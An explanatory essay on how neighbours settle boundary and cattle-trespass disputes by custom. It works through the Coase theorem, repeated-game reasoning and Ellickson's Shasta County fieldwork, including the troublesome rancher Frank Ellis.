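# How neighbours settle boundary disputes by custom instead of law

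## Trespass, bargaining and custom: the ideas behind the cases

Boundary disputes are quarrels between neighbours over who may use a piece of land or water, and over who bears the loss when one neighbour's activity causes damage across the boundary. Courts and statutes supply rules for these disputes, but in many places people ignore them and follow a custom. A custom, or norm, is a rule that a group follows and enforces itself, without the state. Ranchers, whalers and lobstermen have all kept such rules, sometimes when the law was different. Lawyers, economists and anthropologists study these customs to learn how much of the order in everyday life depends on law, and what produces the rest.

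A surprising share of this literature is about cattle. Trespass means entering another person's land, or taking its produce, without permission, and in ranching country the usual trespasser is a cow. A steer walks through a gap in a fence and eats the alfalfa next door. The law can leave that loss where it falls or move it to the owner of the steer, and California has done both. On open range, a cattle owner is generally not liable for accidental trespass on unfenced land. On closed range, the owner is liable for the damage even without any fault. (Both terms describe a legal status and not a way of keeping cattle. Plenty of ranchers on open range fence their herds.)

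The straying cow is a simple problem because it involves only two parties, a crop loss measurable in tons, and a legal rule that either makes the cow's owner liable or doesn't. It became famous because an economist argued that, under certain conditions, people would farm the same way under either rule.

### The rancher and the farmer

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued against a tradition going back to the economist A. C. Pigou. Economists in that tradition held that if a factory's smoke dirties the neighbourhood, the state should make the owner liable, tax the smoke or keep the factory out of the district. Coase objected that either side can be harmed, because stopping the smoke harms the factory owner. Likewise, if some cattle are bound to stray, more meat means fewer crops, and the crop damage depends on the crops being there as well as the cattle. For Coase, the question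 was which harm is more serious.

To work this through he put a cattle-raiser next to a farmer, with no fence between them. The crop sells at $1 a ton, a fence would cost $9 a year, and the damage grows with the herd:

| Steers in the herd | Crop lost per year (tons) | Extra loss from the last steer (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 |

Take the case in which the rancher is liable and bargaining costs nothing. A rancher with two steers who thinks of adding a third will owe the farmer another $3 a year. The third steer is worth having only if it brings in more than $3 after feed and other expenses. If it brings in $4, the rancher adds it, pays the $3 and keeps $1. If it brings in $2, the herd stays at two. (Coase put no price on the meat; the $4 and the $2 only serve to finish the sum.)

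If the law is reversed and the rancher owes nothing, the farmer would lose $3 of crops a year to the third steer and would pay up to $3 to keep it away. If the steer is worth $2 to the rancher, any payment between $2 and $3 leaves both of them better off, and the herd stays at two. If it is worth $4, the farmer's best offer is too low and the herd grows to three. The herds are the same size as when the rancher was liable, because adding the third steer costs the rancher $3 under either rule, whether in damages owed or in the payment of up to $3 that the farmer would have made.

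The fence works the same way. Four steers would destroy $10 worth of crops, so a fence at $9 a year is cheaper. A rancher who wants four steers and is liable for the damage will build it. If the rancher is not liable, the farmer will offer at most $9 a year to be rid of the cattle altogether, because a fence would keep them out for that price. The farmer will offer at most $3 to bring the herd down from four to three, because three steers would still eat $6 worth of crops.

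Coase applied the reasoning to land as well. He supposed a tract that yields $12 of crops and costs $10 to cultivate, next to a herd that destroys $3 worth. Planting it would lose the two neighbours money overall. If the rancher is liable for the damage, he will offer the farmer between $2 (the farmer's profit) and $3 (the damages bill) to leave the tract unplanted. If the rancher is not liable, the farmer would spend $10 to sell $9 of crops, so he leaves the tract unplanted without any payment.

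The general claim, now called the Coase theorem, is that if transaction costs are zero, the choice of liability rule does not change how people use resources such as herds, fences and crops. Transaction costs are the costs of learning the rules, bargaining, and enforcing a claim or an agreement. The law still has a large effect on who ends up richer. With a herd of two, a farmer whom the law protects loses nothing, while an unprotected farmer absorbs $3 of damage and may pay the rancher another $2 to $3 to hold the herd at that size. Coase also thought the law had to establish who holds the right initially, since otherwise the parties have nothing to trade.

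Even in this frictionless world, the rancher might threaten to keep a larger herd than he wants in order to extract a larger payment. Coase granted this but regarded such manoeuvres as preliminaries that do not change the final result. He seems to have dismissed the problem too quickly. The farmer and the rancher can deal only with each other, and any price between $2 and $3 will do, so each may hold out for a better price until the deal falls through. Later critics made the same argument. Ellickson (1986) reports in *Of Coase and Cattle* that by the 1980s even economists at Chicago, where faith in cheap two-party bargaining had been strongest, mostly accepted that such negotiations can be costly.

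### When bargaining is not free

Coase called the assumption that bargaining costs nothing "very unrealistic". People have to find out whom to deal with, tell them they want to make a deal, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps it. They will strike a bargain only if the gain from it exceeds the cost of these steps.

Suppose a rancher's third steer is worth $2 to him and does $3 of damage to his neighbour's corn. Together they are $1 better off without it. If bargaining and then counting the rancher's cattle through the year costs them more than $1, they will not make an agreement. The rancher will then keep three steers if the law does not make him liable for the damage and two if it does, so the legal rule determines how much meat and corn the two farms produce.

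The same reasoning applies to disputes that don't involve cattle. In the 1879 English case *Sturges v. Bridgman*, a doctor built a consulting room against the kitchen wall of a confectioner, who had been running one of his mortars for more than sixty years. The noise made it impossible to listen to a patient's chest, and the court ordered the confectioner to stop. The judges thought they were deciding how people would use that part of London. On Coase's analysis, they were right only if a bargain would have cost more than it was worth. Otherwise, the confectioner could have bought the doctor's consent if the machinery earned him more than the noise cost the doctor.

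Coase also rejected the idea that whoever does the damage should automatically pay where bargaining is expensive. He gave the example of a railway whose sparks set fire to crops. If the railway must pay the market price for every burnt field, the farmer earns the same whether a crop burns or is sold, and has no reason to keep it away from the line. Liability therefore leads to more planting beside the track and more fires. Coase gave figures under which total output was higher when the railway did not have to pay, but noted that other figures would reverse the result. He advised comparing the total result of each arrangement: a market bargain, a single owner for both activities, government regulation, or doing nothing, which is often the cheapest.

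Using the law also has transaction costs, and these matter more for the cases that follow. To collect $3 for a trampled row of corn, a farmer has to know that the field lies in closed range, show whose steer did it, and press a claim. If that costs more than $3, the rule has no practical effect. The legal rule therefore matters more when bargaining is costly and less when using the law is costly, and only fieldwork can show which effect is larger in a given place. Ellickson, a law professor, did that fieldwork in Shasta County, California, where the county board could switch areas from open to closed range. He reported that neighbours there mostly disregarded the rule because it was expensive to learn and enforce.

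In 1981 Coase criticised scholars who kept studying a world without transaction costs, comparing them to augurs inspecting the entrails of a goose.

### Where entitlements come from

An entitlement is what a person may rightfully claim against others, such as a field free of other people's cattle. In Coase's story, entitlements come from the law, and the rancher and the farmer look up the rule and bargain from there. Ellickson worked out what else would be true if neighbours really behaved this way. They would take the legal rules as given and never try to change them. They would object to every violation, since enforcement would take no money or effort. Neighbours who dealt with each other over water, fences and cattle would settle each matter separately.

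Scholars call the view behind this picture legal centralism. *Beastly Neighbors*, Yngvesson's 1993 review of Ellickson's later book, describes legal centralists as believing that the state is the basis of political organization and that law forms a single hierarchy of norms. Thomas Hobbes held an early version of this view in the seventeenth century. He believed that without a state to punish offenders, people would live in a war of all against all. Legal pluralists argue instead that a society contains many groups that make and enforce their own rules, and that these rules matter most in much of daily conduct.

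The political scientist Rutten (1997) collects several of the pluralists' many examples in *Anarchy, Order, and the Law*. Manufacturers in Wisconsin kept up business relations for decades with few formal contracts and fewer lawsuits. At medieval trade fairs, merchants took their disputes to private judges, and other merchants might stop trading with a loser who refused to pay. In parts of East Africa, an official known as the leopard-skin chief settled quarrels over cattle. He had no power to enforce his decisions, but both sides complied, partly out of respect for him and partly because others would punish them if they did not.

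These cases show that order does not always need a state to enforce it. They are weaker evidence on whether custom can do without law entirely. The Wisconsin firms operated in a country with courts, and a rancher who respects his neighbour's field relies on a recorded deed. Ellickson partly concedes this, since the groups in his theory start from basic rules, "legal or otherwise", that secure people's rights. Yngvesson goes further and denies that one can separate law from neighbourliness, because people who petition, sue and lobby over stray cattle are shaping both at once.

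### Why a neighbour keeps a rule that no court enforces

The prisoner's dilemma is a compact modern form of Hobbes's worry. In this game, two people would both gain from cooperating, but each gains more by cheating. Suppose that every season each of two ranchers either cooperates, by keeping cattle at home and doing a fair share of the fence work, or cheats, by letting the herd graze next door and leaving the fence to the other. Suppose also that a rancher who cheats a cooperator gets a payoff of T = 5, while the cooperator gets 0. Each gets R = 3 if both cooperate and P = 1 if both cheat.

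If the two neighbours meet only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Cheating yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a cheat. Both therefore cheat and get 1, though they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A promise beforehand does not help, because neither has a reason to keep it.

Neighbours do not meet only once, and in repeated dealings each can answer a breach by withdrawing cooperation later. Take the harshest answer, in which a single breach ends cooperation for good. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a person gives to the next round compared with this one. A rancher who cooperates for ever gets

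R + dR + d²R + ... = R/(1 − d).

A rancher who cheats now gets T once and P in every round after that:

T + dP + d²P + ... = T + dP/(1 − d).

Cooperating is at least as good when R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T − d(T − P), and therefore

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is the one-time gain from cheating, and the bottom is that gain plus the loss, R − P, in each later round. With the numbers above, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. At d = 0.6, cooperation is worth 7.5 and cheating 6.5. At d = 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7. Rutten's own example, with payoffs of 15, 10 and 5, gives the same threshold. The threat is also believable, because once both neighbours expect cheating, neither can do better by cooperating alone.

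For neighbours, d combines patience with the chance that there will be a next round. A rancher who values next year's dollar at 95 cents today, and thinks it 90 per cent likely that both families will still be there, has a d of about 0.86 and good reason to mend the fence. If the same rancher expects to sell up in the spring and puts the chance at 30 per cent, d falls below 0.3 and the threat no longer deters. A bigger temptation raises the threshold, from 0.5 when T = 5 to 0.75 when T = 9. A smaller loss from the quarrel also raises it. For a neighbour strong enough not to need the other's cooperation (R = P), the threshold is 1 and the quarrel is no threat.

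Most neighbours deal with each other on many matters at once, which sociologists call a multiplex relationship. Ellickson's ranchers shared water supplies, controlled burns, fence repairs, social events and a volunteer fire department. Such ties help sustain cooperation most when the temptation to cheat is greater in some matters than in others. Suppose that T = 9 for straying cattle (threshold 0.75) and T = 4 for fence repair (threshold 1/3), with R = 3 and P = 1 for both. If a breach in either ends cooperation in both, the payoffs add up and the joint threshold is (13 − 6)/(13 − 2), or about 0.64. Two neighbours with d = 0.7 could not keep the cattle rule on its own, but they can keep it when it is linked to fence repair.

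Wider groups can do something similar even when their members seldom deal with each other directly. Rutten's version of the rule is to punish anyone who cheats "me or my friends". Everyone then has to know how everyone else has behaved, and gathering that knowledge can use up the gains. This is why it matters that a group is close-knit, meaning that its members can all sanction one another and know enough about one another's conduct to do so. Ellickson's definition, as Yngvesson quotes it, requires that informal power be "broadly distributed" and that information circulate easily. She doubts that his ranchers and the newcomers on small plots nearby fitted that description, because the newcomers had fewer allies and weaker ties to local officials.

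The sanction is self-help, meaning enforcement by the injured person or their neighbours, which can range from gossip to destroying property. Real self-help is seldom as drastic as the rule in the model, under which one breach ends cooperation for good. Among people with livestock, that rule would end cooperation the first time a steer knocked over a rotten fence post.

The inequality gives the conditions under which cooperation can last, but it does not explain how cooperation begins. Two neighbours who have always cheated each other are also in a stable position, whatever the value of d. Rutten adds that repeated dealings can sustain morally bad norms as easily as good ones, which enthusiasts for custom tend to overlook. Ranchers who agree to keep newcomers off the water can enforce that agreement with the same threats they use to make one another keep their cattle at home.

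## Shasta County: cattle trespass and the law that ranchers did not use

Ellickson wanted to see whether real neighbours behave like Coase's rancher and farmer, so he needed a place where the liability rule varied from one area to the next and had changed within people's memory. He considered about half a dozen candidates in California and chose Shasta County, at the northern end of the Central Valley. A 1945 state law let the county's elected Board of Supervisors turn open range into closed range by declaring that an area was no longer "devoted chiefly to grazing". The supervisors had done this dozens of times, and by 1981 the county had 28 closed areas, a patchwork found in no other California county. Most of these areas were near the city of Redding, and the rest were scattered through open country.

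If neighbours took their entitlements from the law, each of these votes should have set off new bargains about herds and fences.

### Ranchers, ranchettes and fences

Most of Shasta County is mountain forest. Farms and ranches covered about 16 per cent of the land. Harvested crops covered only 1 per cent, mostly hay for livestock, so cattle pastures rarely bordered cornfields. A rancher's neighbour was more likely to be another rancher, a hay farmer or the owner of a ranchette, a lot of five to forty acres with a mobile home or an owner-built house. Retirees and younger people from California's cities had been buying ranchettes in the foothills, and some kept a few animals as a hobby.

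Ellickson divides the ranchers into traditionalists and modernists. Traditionalists let their cattle wander untended each summer through unfenced mountain forest leased from timber companies or the federal government. Modernists irrigated some of their pasture and kept their herds behind fences all year. Both groups usually wanted the range to stay open, though the modernists had much less at stake.

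In Coase's example, a fence is worth building only for the crops it saves. In Shasta County, fences also protected ranchers' cattle from predators, rustlers, poisonous plants and bulls of worthless pedigree. In 1982 ranchers paid about $10 a month to graze a cow and calf on fenced land, and about $3 on unfenced land. Ellickson takes the $7 difference as a rough measure of what the protection was worth to them.

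That difference could pay for a fence on grassland. Wire and posts cost about $2,000 a mile, and nearly all ranchers built their own fences. A square mile of unirrigated grassland, at ten to twenty acres for each cow and calf, carries 32 to 64 pairs. If the season lasts six months, the $7 comes to between $1,300 and $2,700 a year. The $8,000 of materials for a fence all the way round would pay for itself in three to six years, even if the fence prevented no trespass damage. In the mountains, where a traditionalist might need 300 acres per pair, a square mile carries two pairs and the same fence would never pay for itself. These sums are rough, but they make it doubtful that liability for a neighbour's eaten grass would have changed the decision whether to fence in either place.

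### The fieldwork

In December 1973 the supervisors closed a rectangle of 56 square miles around the hamlet of Round Mountain. In February 1982 they rejected a petition to close the area around Oak Run, just to the south-west. Ellickson could therefore compare the same people before and after a closure, and people on either side of a legal boundary at the same time.

Ellickson concentrated on the southern edge of the 1973 closed-range rectangle. None of the people who drew up the petition lived near that edge, and it ran straight for eight miles across country that climbed from 2,100 feet to 4,400, so its placement was close to random. If they had bent it to take in the worst trouble spots, any difference between the two sides might have come from the existing trouble and not from the law.

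He spoke to 73 people, most of them in the summer of 1982. Twenty-eight owned land in the area: 11 cattle ranchers, 4 farmers who mainly grew feed, and 13 ranchette owners. Eleven of these landowners were inside the closed rectangle, ten were within three miles of its southern border, and three had land on both sides. Seventeen sat for conversations of an hour and a half to two hours, and eight talked by telephone for about fifteen minutes. He also held 50 interviews with specialists, among them judges, attorneys, insurance adjusters, county officials, fence contractors and directors of the Shasta County Cattlemen's Association. (Five people counted both as landowners and as specialists. The names of private individuals are his pseudonyms.)

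Ellickson acknowledges that his interview sample was small and not random. He looked for people who owned cattle, had suffered trespasses or had fought over closures, and made a particular effort to find the owners of the largest ranches and farms. His interviewees were probably older, better off and longer settled than the average landowner. He admits that cooperative people were somewhat over-represented, which could bias a study of cooperation. He used no standard questionnaire, partly because he feared it would make people uneasy. Some memories were surely faulty, and he suspected a few landowners of retelling events in their own favour.

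To check the interviews, he compared different people's accounts of the same incident and searched court records. He also obtained aerial photographs that federal agencies had taken in October 1973, two months before the closure, and in August 1980. A geobotanist who analysed them found no differences in land use, across the line or between the two dates, that cast doubt on the interviews. The photographs are a weak test, though, because the aircraft flew too high to show fences or cows, and landowners might already have been expecting the closure by October 1973.

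### The law on each side of the line

Under the closed-range rule, which is the old English one, a cattle owner is liable for damage his animals do to a neighbour's land, whether or not the land is fenced. Under the open-range rule, he is generally not liable for damage to unfenced land, even if he was careless.

The legislature had adopted the open-range rule for the whole state in 1850, when cattle were common and fields were few. Ellickson thinks it was probably the more efficient rule at the time, since fencing a few fields is cheaper than fencing the range around them, and one farmer can decide to fence without organising all the cattle owners nearby. As farming spread, the legislature closed the range in one county after another. In 1915 it made the English rule the default in most of California but exempted six thinly populated northern counties, including Shasta.

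Livestock owners were still liable in some cases on open range. Owners of goats, pigs and vicious dogs were liable throughout the county. A cattle owner was liable if his animals went through or over a "lawful fence" that entirely enclosed the victim's land. To count as lawful, a wire fence needs three tightly stretched strands of barbed wire on firm posts no more than 16½ feet apart, with one strand at least four feet off the ground. A cattle owner was also liable if he deliberately put his animals on someone else's land, fenced or not. Under some precedents, he was also liable if he left them where they were substantially certain to wander onto it.

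A victim with a valid claim could sue for damages or ask the court to forbid further trespasses. He could also seize the animals and bill the owner for their keep if he notified the state's Director of Agriculture. He could drive them off with reasonable force but not shoot them. In Mendocino County, a closed-range county, a fruit grower who killed livestock in his unfenced orchard without first warning the owner was convicted of maliciously maiming animals.

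### What people believed the law to be

Ellickson found nobody in the county, lawyers included, with a complete working knowledge of these rules. The county's Animal Control Officer and the state's Brand Inspector were the best informed, though neither had legal training. Both owned copies of the closed-range map and the relevant statutes, but neither had heard that deliberate trespass is unlawful on open range.

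Of the 25 landowners Ellickson asked, 21 correctly said whether their land lay in open or closed range. That share is probably far higher than usual, because many of them lived near Oak Run or Round Mountain and he arrived about six months after the Oak Run vote, the climax of a fight that had caught the attention of perhaps 80 per cent of local adults. Only three of the 11 people he asked had known the status of their land when they bought it.

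On the content of the law, residents thought in black and white. On closed range the victim "had the rights", and on open range the cattleman did. They were right about closed range, but on open range they missed the exceptions:

| Event | Law on closed range | Law on open range | What most residents believed about open range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle stray onto unfenced land | Owner liable | Owner not liable | Owner not liable |
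| Cattle get through a lawful fence | Owner liable | Owner liable | Owner not liable |
| Owner drives cattle onto unfenced land | Owner liable | Owner liable | Owner not liable |
| Goats or pigs stray | Owner liable | Owner liable | Owner not liable |

Even two of the most sophisticated open-range ranchers did not know that a lawful fence strengthens a farmer's claim. The cowhands of Frank Ellis, a rancher near Oak Run, drove his herds across other people's land, but no landowner suspected that he might be breaking the law.

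Judges, attorneys and insurance adjusters were in some ways worse informed about trespass law than the ranchers. They tended to assume, wrongly, that a cattleman on closed range was liable only if he had been negligent, because negligence is the usual standard in modern American accident law. They also knew almost nothing about where the closed areas were. One attorney who lived in the countryside and raised livestock on the side was wrong about whether his own land was open or closed range. Of the four adjusters who handled trespass claims, one thought the whole county was closed range, and another thought "closed range" meant places with fences. The other two knew a little more, but both implied that they would not look up the type of range before settling a claim. Ellickson attributes this ignorance to lack of practice, since trespass claims almost never reached these professionals.

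### The customs of neighbours

Rural residents believed that an owner is responsible for what his animals do, and most cattlemen applied this as firmly on open range as on closed range. They gave moral reasons. One compared free grazing to sitting down uninvited to a dinner that another man's wife had cooked. Pete Schultz, an attorney who also ranched, considered a cattleman "morally obligated to fence" to protect a neighbour's crops, even on open range. A few traditionalists thought instead that people who objected to stray cattle should fence them out. Traditionalists generally followed the custom less carefully, and Ellickson suggests this was because they had fewer and shorter dealings with the people who encountered their cattle.

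Neighbours also expected the victim to bear minor damage from an isolated trespass without complaint. He was to telephone the owner and help get the animal back. Both treated the call as a service, since the owner had a valuable animal on the loose. A good neighbour whose animal had strayed came promptly, apologised and thanked the caller. Two ranching families near Oak Run were known for doing this.

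People found it easier to put up with small losses because wild animals caused so many of them. Thousands of deer and elk passed through the area in late winter and spring, and one rancher expected to find 30 to 40 deer in his hayfield every night. John Woodbury, an alfalfa farmer who had campaigned for the 1973 closure, reckoned that deer and elk had eaten more of his crop than cattle ever had. Most residents also expected to be on both sides of a trespass sooner or later, if only through a dog. If two ranchers each lost $40 worth of grass a year to the other's strays, and preparing and arguing over a bill cost each of them $15, billing each other would leave both $15 poorer than if neither had sent a bill.

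Ranchers showed the same restraint over the cost of feeding strays. A rancher who found a neighbour's cow in his herd would tell the owner, and the two often agreed to leave it there until the next round-up, which might be months away, because separating one animal from a herd is a nuisance. The feed could cost between $10 and $100 per animal, but the largest ranchers Ellickson interviewed had never billed anyone for feed or been billed for it. If ranchers could not tell whose animal it was, they left it for the Brand Inspector on their next trip to the auction yard, without asking for payment. The Brand Inspector estimated that they dropped off about 300 strays a year.

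This works well between two ranchers, but a hay farmer with no cattle has no strays of his own to offset his neighbour's. Custom allowed him to keep a mental account of his losses and eventually to act on an imbalance. The account covered all their dealings, so a farmer whose hay had suffered might consider it settled if the rancher had been generous with water. An anonymous review on the blog Astral Codex Ten of *Order Without Law*, the 1991 book that grew out of the article, gives the hypothetical example of a rancher who won't help with the shared fence but makes up for it by looking after his neighbour's place during a holiday. If an account stayed badly out of balance, the neighbour who was owed could get even in ways that ranged from gossip to harming the animals.

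### Brennan's hay

Larry Brennan, who raised a few horses on a large ranchette near Oak Run, lost six to seven tons of baled hay to Ellis's cattle. He put the loss at $300 to $500. He had a strong legal claim because Ellis's trespass was intentional, but he did not know that. He had stacked the bales on unfenced land in open range, where his neighbours believed the law gave him no claim.

When Ellis heard about the hay, he told Brennan to come and take some from his barn. This was the proper response under local custom, and Ellis followed it even though many of his neighbours considered him a bully. In Coase's story with a rancher who is not liable, by contrast, Brennan would have had to pay Ellis to keep the cattle away.

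Brennan turned the offer down. He thought that he was partly to blame for leaving the hay unfenced, and he preferred to have Ellis in his debt, because a creditor would have more influence over what Ellis did next. In effect he gave up as much as $500 worth of hay to improve his position in later dealings. (He seems not to have blamed the open range. When neighbours petitioned to close it because of Ellis, Brennan drafted the counter-petition.)

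A credit like this is useful only if the debtor stays and cares about the debt. Ellis was largely indifferent to what his neighbours thought of him, and he left the county in May 1982. Ellickson does not record Brennan receiving anything for his hay.

### Money, lawyers and the court files

Residents disliked settling a trespass in cash even when nobody disputed the debt. If a goat ate a neighbour's tomatoes, the owner was supposed to help replant them, because paying for them would treat the neighbour like a stranger. Kevin O'Hara, whose cattle had destroyed less than $100 worth of a neighbour's corn, struggled to persuade the neighbour to take his money. O'Hara said that he would have felt just as responsible on open range as on closed range. Some decades earlier, the father of the Cattlemen's Association president had paid for trespass damage in a closed area just south of the county,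 and other cattlemen rebuked him for setting a precedent.

Landowners disapproved even more of going to law. They told Ellickson that good neighbours do not sue, that only the lawyers make money, and that things balance out in the long run. Half of the remarks he quotes on the subject came from people whose land was on closed range, which gave them the strongest legal rights.

People often claim to be more forbearing than they are, so court records are a useful check on what they say. In the justice court at Burney, the small-claims files for 1980 held no animal trespass case, and the clerks could recall none in their four years there. In the Central Valley Justice Court, the small claims from August 1981 to June 1982 included none either, and a clerk with eleven years in the job could not remember one. But the clerk had forgotten at least one case, because a ranchette owner, Doug Heinz,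 had sued Ellis over stray cattle in that court in January 1981. The courts kept no index by subject, so for most years Ellickson depended on clerks' memories and may have missed a few cases. He is unlikely to have missed many, so lawsuits appear to have been rare even though every landowner he interviewed had suffered at least one trespass.

Public officials rarely dealt with trespassing cattle either. The Animal Control Office impounded only one cow between 1980 and 1982, a stray found within a block of the county animal shelter. The district attorney from 1965 to 1979 could not recall any prosecution for cattle trespass on private land.

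Insurance let trespass victims recover money without suing, but few used it. Adjusters' answers implied that the two companies most likely to cover such losses received fewer than ten trespass claims a year from the whole county. In the typical claim, a ranchette family's horse had trampled a neighbour's shrubs. Two or three claims a year came from homeowners or ranchette owners against ranchers. An adjuster for the company that insured most of the ranchers could not recall any rancher claiming for trespass damage in twenty years.

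Only two trespass victims in the Round Mountain and Oak Run area turned out to have consulted attorneys. One was Heinz and the other was Tom Hailey, whose family had owned a tract of foothill forest for three generations. In about 1978 Hailey found cattle belonging to Curtis McCall, a retired engineer, on partly fenced land. McCall acted as if they had strayed in by accident. Hailey later found a salt block there of the kind ranchers put out for their herds, and concluded that McCall had brought the cattle in and lied about it. He seized the block and saw an attorney, and he and McCall agreed on a small payment.

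Heinz and Hailey both had land on open range, and the law was on their side. Each had first tried to settle the matter informally and had come to think his opponent was dishonest. Neither pair of opponents fitted comfortably into local society. Hailey had a reputation as a recluse, and his family disparagingly called McCall a "Texan".

### Sharing the cost of a fence

The 1991 book has a chapter on who pays for boundary fences, which involve larger sums than a few dollars' worth of grass. Under state law, neighbours must sometimes share the upkeep of a fence, and a landowner who builds one can sometimes make his neighbour pay part of the cost later. According to the reviewer at Astral Codex Ten, most cattlemen did not know this and would have ignored it if they had. A rancher who wanted a new or better fence talked to his neighbour first, and they usually agreed to divide materials and labour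 roughly in proportion to the number of cattle each kept near the line. If one had 60 head there and the other 20, they would pay about $1,500 and $500 towards $2,000 of materials for a mile of fence. Ranchers did not ask crop farmers to contribute, because the fence was there to hold the ranchers' animals. Neighbours sometimes could not agree, but this caused little ill feeling.

Fence upkeep was less formal. A mile took about half a day's work a year, and each rancher made repairs when he saw the need. If one did nothing for years, his neighbour would complain.

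*Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, an article on trespass law in Britain's former colonies, summarises the same findings slightly differently. It reports that ranch and ranchette owners split the cost of new fences on open range, but that on closed range a rancher paid the whole cost of keeping his cattle out of a ranchette owner's garden. Although this suggests that the law affected who paid, the two accounts may be compatible. A ranchette owner with a garden and no cattle owes nothing under the proportional rule, so the rancher would pay for the whole fence on either type of range. Both accounts report that neighbours never billed one another for repairs.

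It is not obvious why ranchers never paid their neighbours for fencing work. One explanation is that such work is hard to price. A review essay, *Among the Tribes of Shasta County* (1993), raises a good objection. Most ranchers presumably hire day labour at some time, so they know the going rate or can easily find it out. The essay suggests that people may refuse to pay because of what it means to be a neighbour, and that the pricing looks difficult only because nobody does it. Similarly, Americans calculate a 15 per cent restaurant tip almost without thinking, but friends often divide a bill equally even when it would be easy to work out what each of them ate. If the essay is right, transaction costs do not fully explain these customs, and some of the apparent savings are by-products of the customs.

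### High transaction costs, not low ones

Ellickson concludes that Coase correctly predicted that changing the liability rule would not change the outcome. The rule did not affect the quality of the fences between ranches and farms, for example, and Ellickson found no case in which the type of range affected how residents resolved a trespass dispute. But Coase attributed this result to free bargaining, whereas Ellickson argues that the law failed to change conduct in Shasta County "not because transaction costs are low, but because transaction costs are high". Residents did not need to bargain around a new rule because they had not been using the old one. Learning the law and pressing a claim cost more than most trespasses were worth, and neighbours who expected to deal with one another for years could enforce a custom with little effort or expense.

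Caplan (1992), in a review of the book, quotes its criticism that Coase wrongly assumed people can learn and enforce their initial rights without effort and face transaction costs only when they start to bargain. Caplan adds that economists usually treat high transaction costs as a reason for the state to choose the right rule, but if those costs include learning the rule, people will ignore whatever the state chooses. This argument works for eaten grass but is weaker when the loss is large enough to justify a lawyer's fee.

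Most of the landowners interviewed already knew what type of range they lived on and had a simple idea of what it meant, so ignorance cannot be the main reason they left the law alone. Victims on closed range believed, correctly, that the law entitled them to damages, but they still did not claim, which fits the explanation that enforcement costs deterred them. Those costs do less to explain the behaviour of the rancher on open range. He believed that he owed nothing, and he could have kept that immunity without expense by ignoring the telephone. He fetched his steer because he thought it right, or because he cared what his neighbours would say or do.

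The evidence on gossip is thinner than the evidence on lawsuits. Yngvesson points out that it consists largely of residents' own remarks, and that nobody checked whether gossip worked as they claimed. The finding on fences is weak for a different reason. Ranchers in the grasslands and foothills would have fenced under any rule to protect their own herds, so unchanged fencing does not by itself show that people ignored the law.

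Closing the range did have some effect. Traditionalists disliked running loose cattle on closed range because they feared having to pay motorists who hit the animals. This fear rested on a mistaken idea of what a closure did, but the reviewer at Astral Codex Ten reports that they gave up their grazing leases in an area after a closure. Woodbury's alfalfa was inside the rectangle that the supervisors closed in 1973, and that year cattle got into it almost every week. Many of the mountain lessees then let their leases lapse, and by the early 1980s cattle got in only a couple of times a year, though Woodbury had never asked their owners for money.

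## Frank Ellis at Oak Run: a neighbour whom custom could not restrain

The customs of Shasta County worked because most livestock owners cared what their neighbours thought of them, but Frank Ellis did not. Ellis, a rancher and real estate broker, moved to the county in about 1973, at age 58, and bought a 2,500-acre working ranch two miles west of Oak Run.

In the late 1970s he built up the largest ranching business in the foothills. He leased federal land west of his ranch, and in 1978 he persuaded the absentee owners of the area's largest ranching estate to hire him as manager, which gave him another 20 square miles of pasture. He bought hundreds of cattle on credit. His holdings did not touch one another, so his hands drove the herds across other people's unfenced land and let them graze there, which Ellis wrongly thought open range allowed. By 1981 he had two to three thousand cattle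 running loose in country where almost every other rancher used fences. (Ellis declined to be interviewed, so this account of him comes from other people, many of whom had reason to dislike him.)

Most of the land Ellis's cattle crossed belonged to speculators, who if anything liked having the brush eaten down. But the ranchette owners near Oak Run suffered, and at least eight of them built fences at their own expense to keep his animals out.

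One of the angriest neighbours was Doug Heinz, a craftsman from southern California. In 1978 he moved with his wife and small children to a 20-acre ranchette about a mile from Ellis's ranch. He kept a few horses and cows there behind a five-strand barbed wire fence. Three or four times in 1979, some of Ellis's cattle jumped the fence or broke through it. Heinz telephoned Ellis, as custom required. Ellis sent men, who chased the cattle around the field until the animals were tired enough to go back through the fence, but never repaired the damage. One snowy day, Heinz found that Ellis's men had dropped hay for 200 cattle in his driveway. The herd that gathered there, which included cows with new calves, frightened his children. Heinz bought a shotgun and called the sheriff.

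### Gossip, threats and rustling

Ellickson sorts residents' responses to a bad neighbour into four kinds, from least to most serious: self-help, complaints to county officials, informal claims for money, and lawsuits. Shooting a neighbour's steer counts as self-help, so it surprisingly ranks as less serious than sending him a bill.

Self-help usually began with gossip. One resident said he had deliberately spread word that a traditionalist had been rude when collecting some strays, and that the man apologised. If gossip failed, a victim might drive the animals somewhere inconvenient for their owner, as two landowners admitted doing. Six others volunteered that they had threatened to kill an animal if it came back. People had reason to believe such threats. Ellickson learned the identity of two people who had shot trespassing cattle, and another landowner told him about running an uncooperative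 neighbour's steer into a fence. A rancher troubled by a trespassing bull told a senior law enforcement official that he wanted to castrate it. The official answered that he "would have deaf ears", and the rancher said he then castrated the bull.

Ellickson could not estimate how often people went this far, but he considers fear of it one of the main reasons for order in the county. One traditionalist said he responded to ranchette owners' complaints because he feared they would poison or shoot his stock.

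None of this restrained Ellis. The ranchette owners could see that he did not care what they thought, but they expected him to care what other large ranchers thought, so they reported him to the directors of the Shasta County Cattlemen's Association. He was indifferent to the cattlemen too. The Association's president, Bob Bosworth, explained that Ellis hadn't been in the county "all that long", though by then he had been there for about nine years. It may have mattered more that Ellis had his own ranch hands and managed land for absentee owners, so his neighbours had little help to withhold. In the repeated game described earlier, a player who loses nothing when cooperation ends has no reason to fear a quarrel, however long he expects to stay.

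Harsher self-help did cost Ellis some money. One Oak Run resident said that people were rustling Ellis's cattle, and suggested he have a T-shirt made with the words "Eat Ellis Beef. Everyone in Oak Run Does!" A yearling sold for about $375 at auction in 1982. A few missing animals are a small loss in a herd of thousands, and Ellickson does not report that the thefts changed how Ellis ran his cattle.

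### Officials, bills and lawsuits

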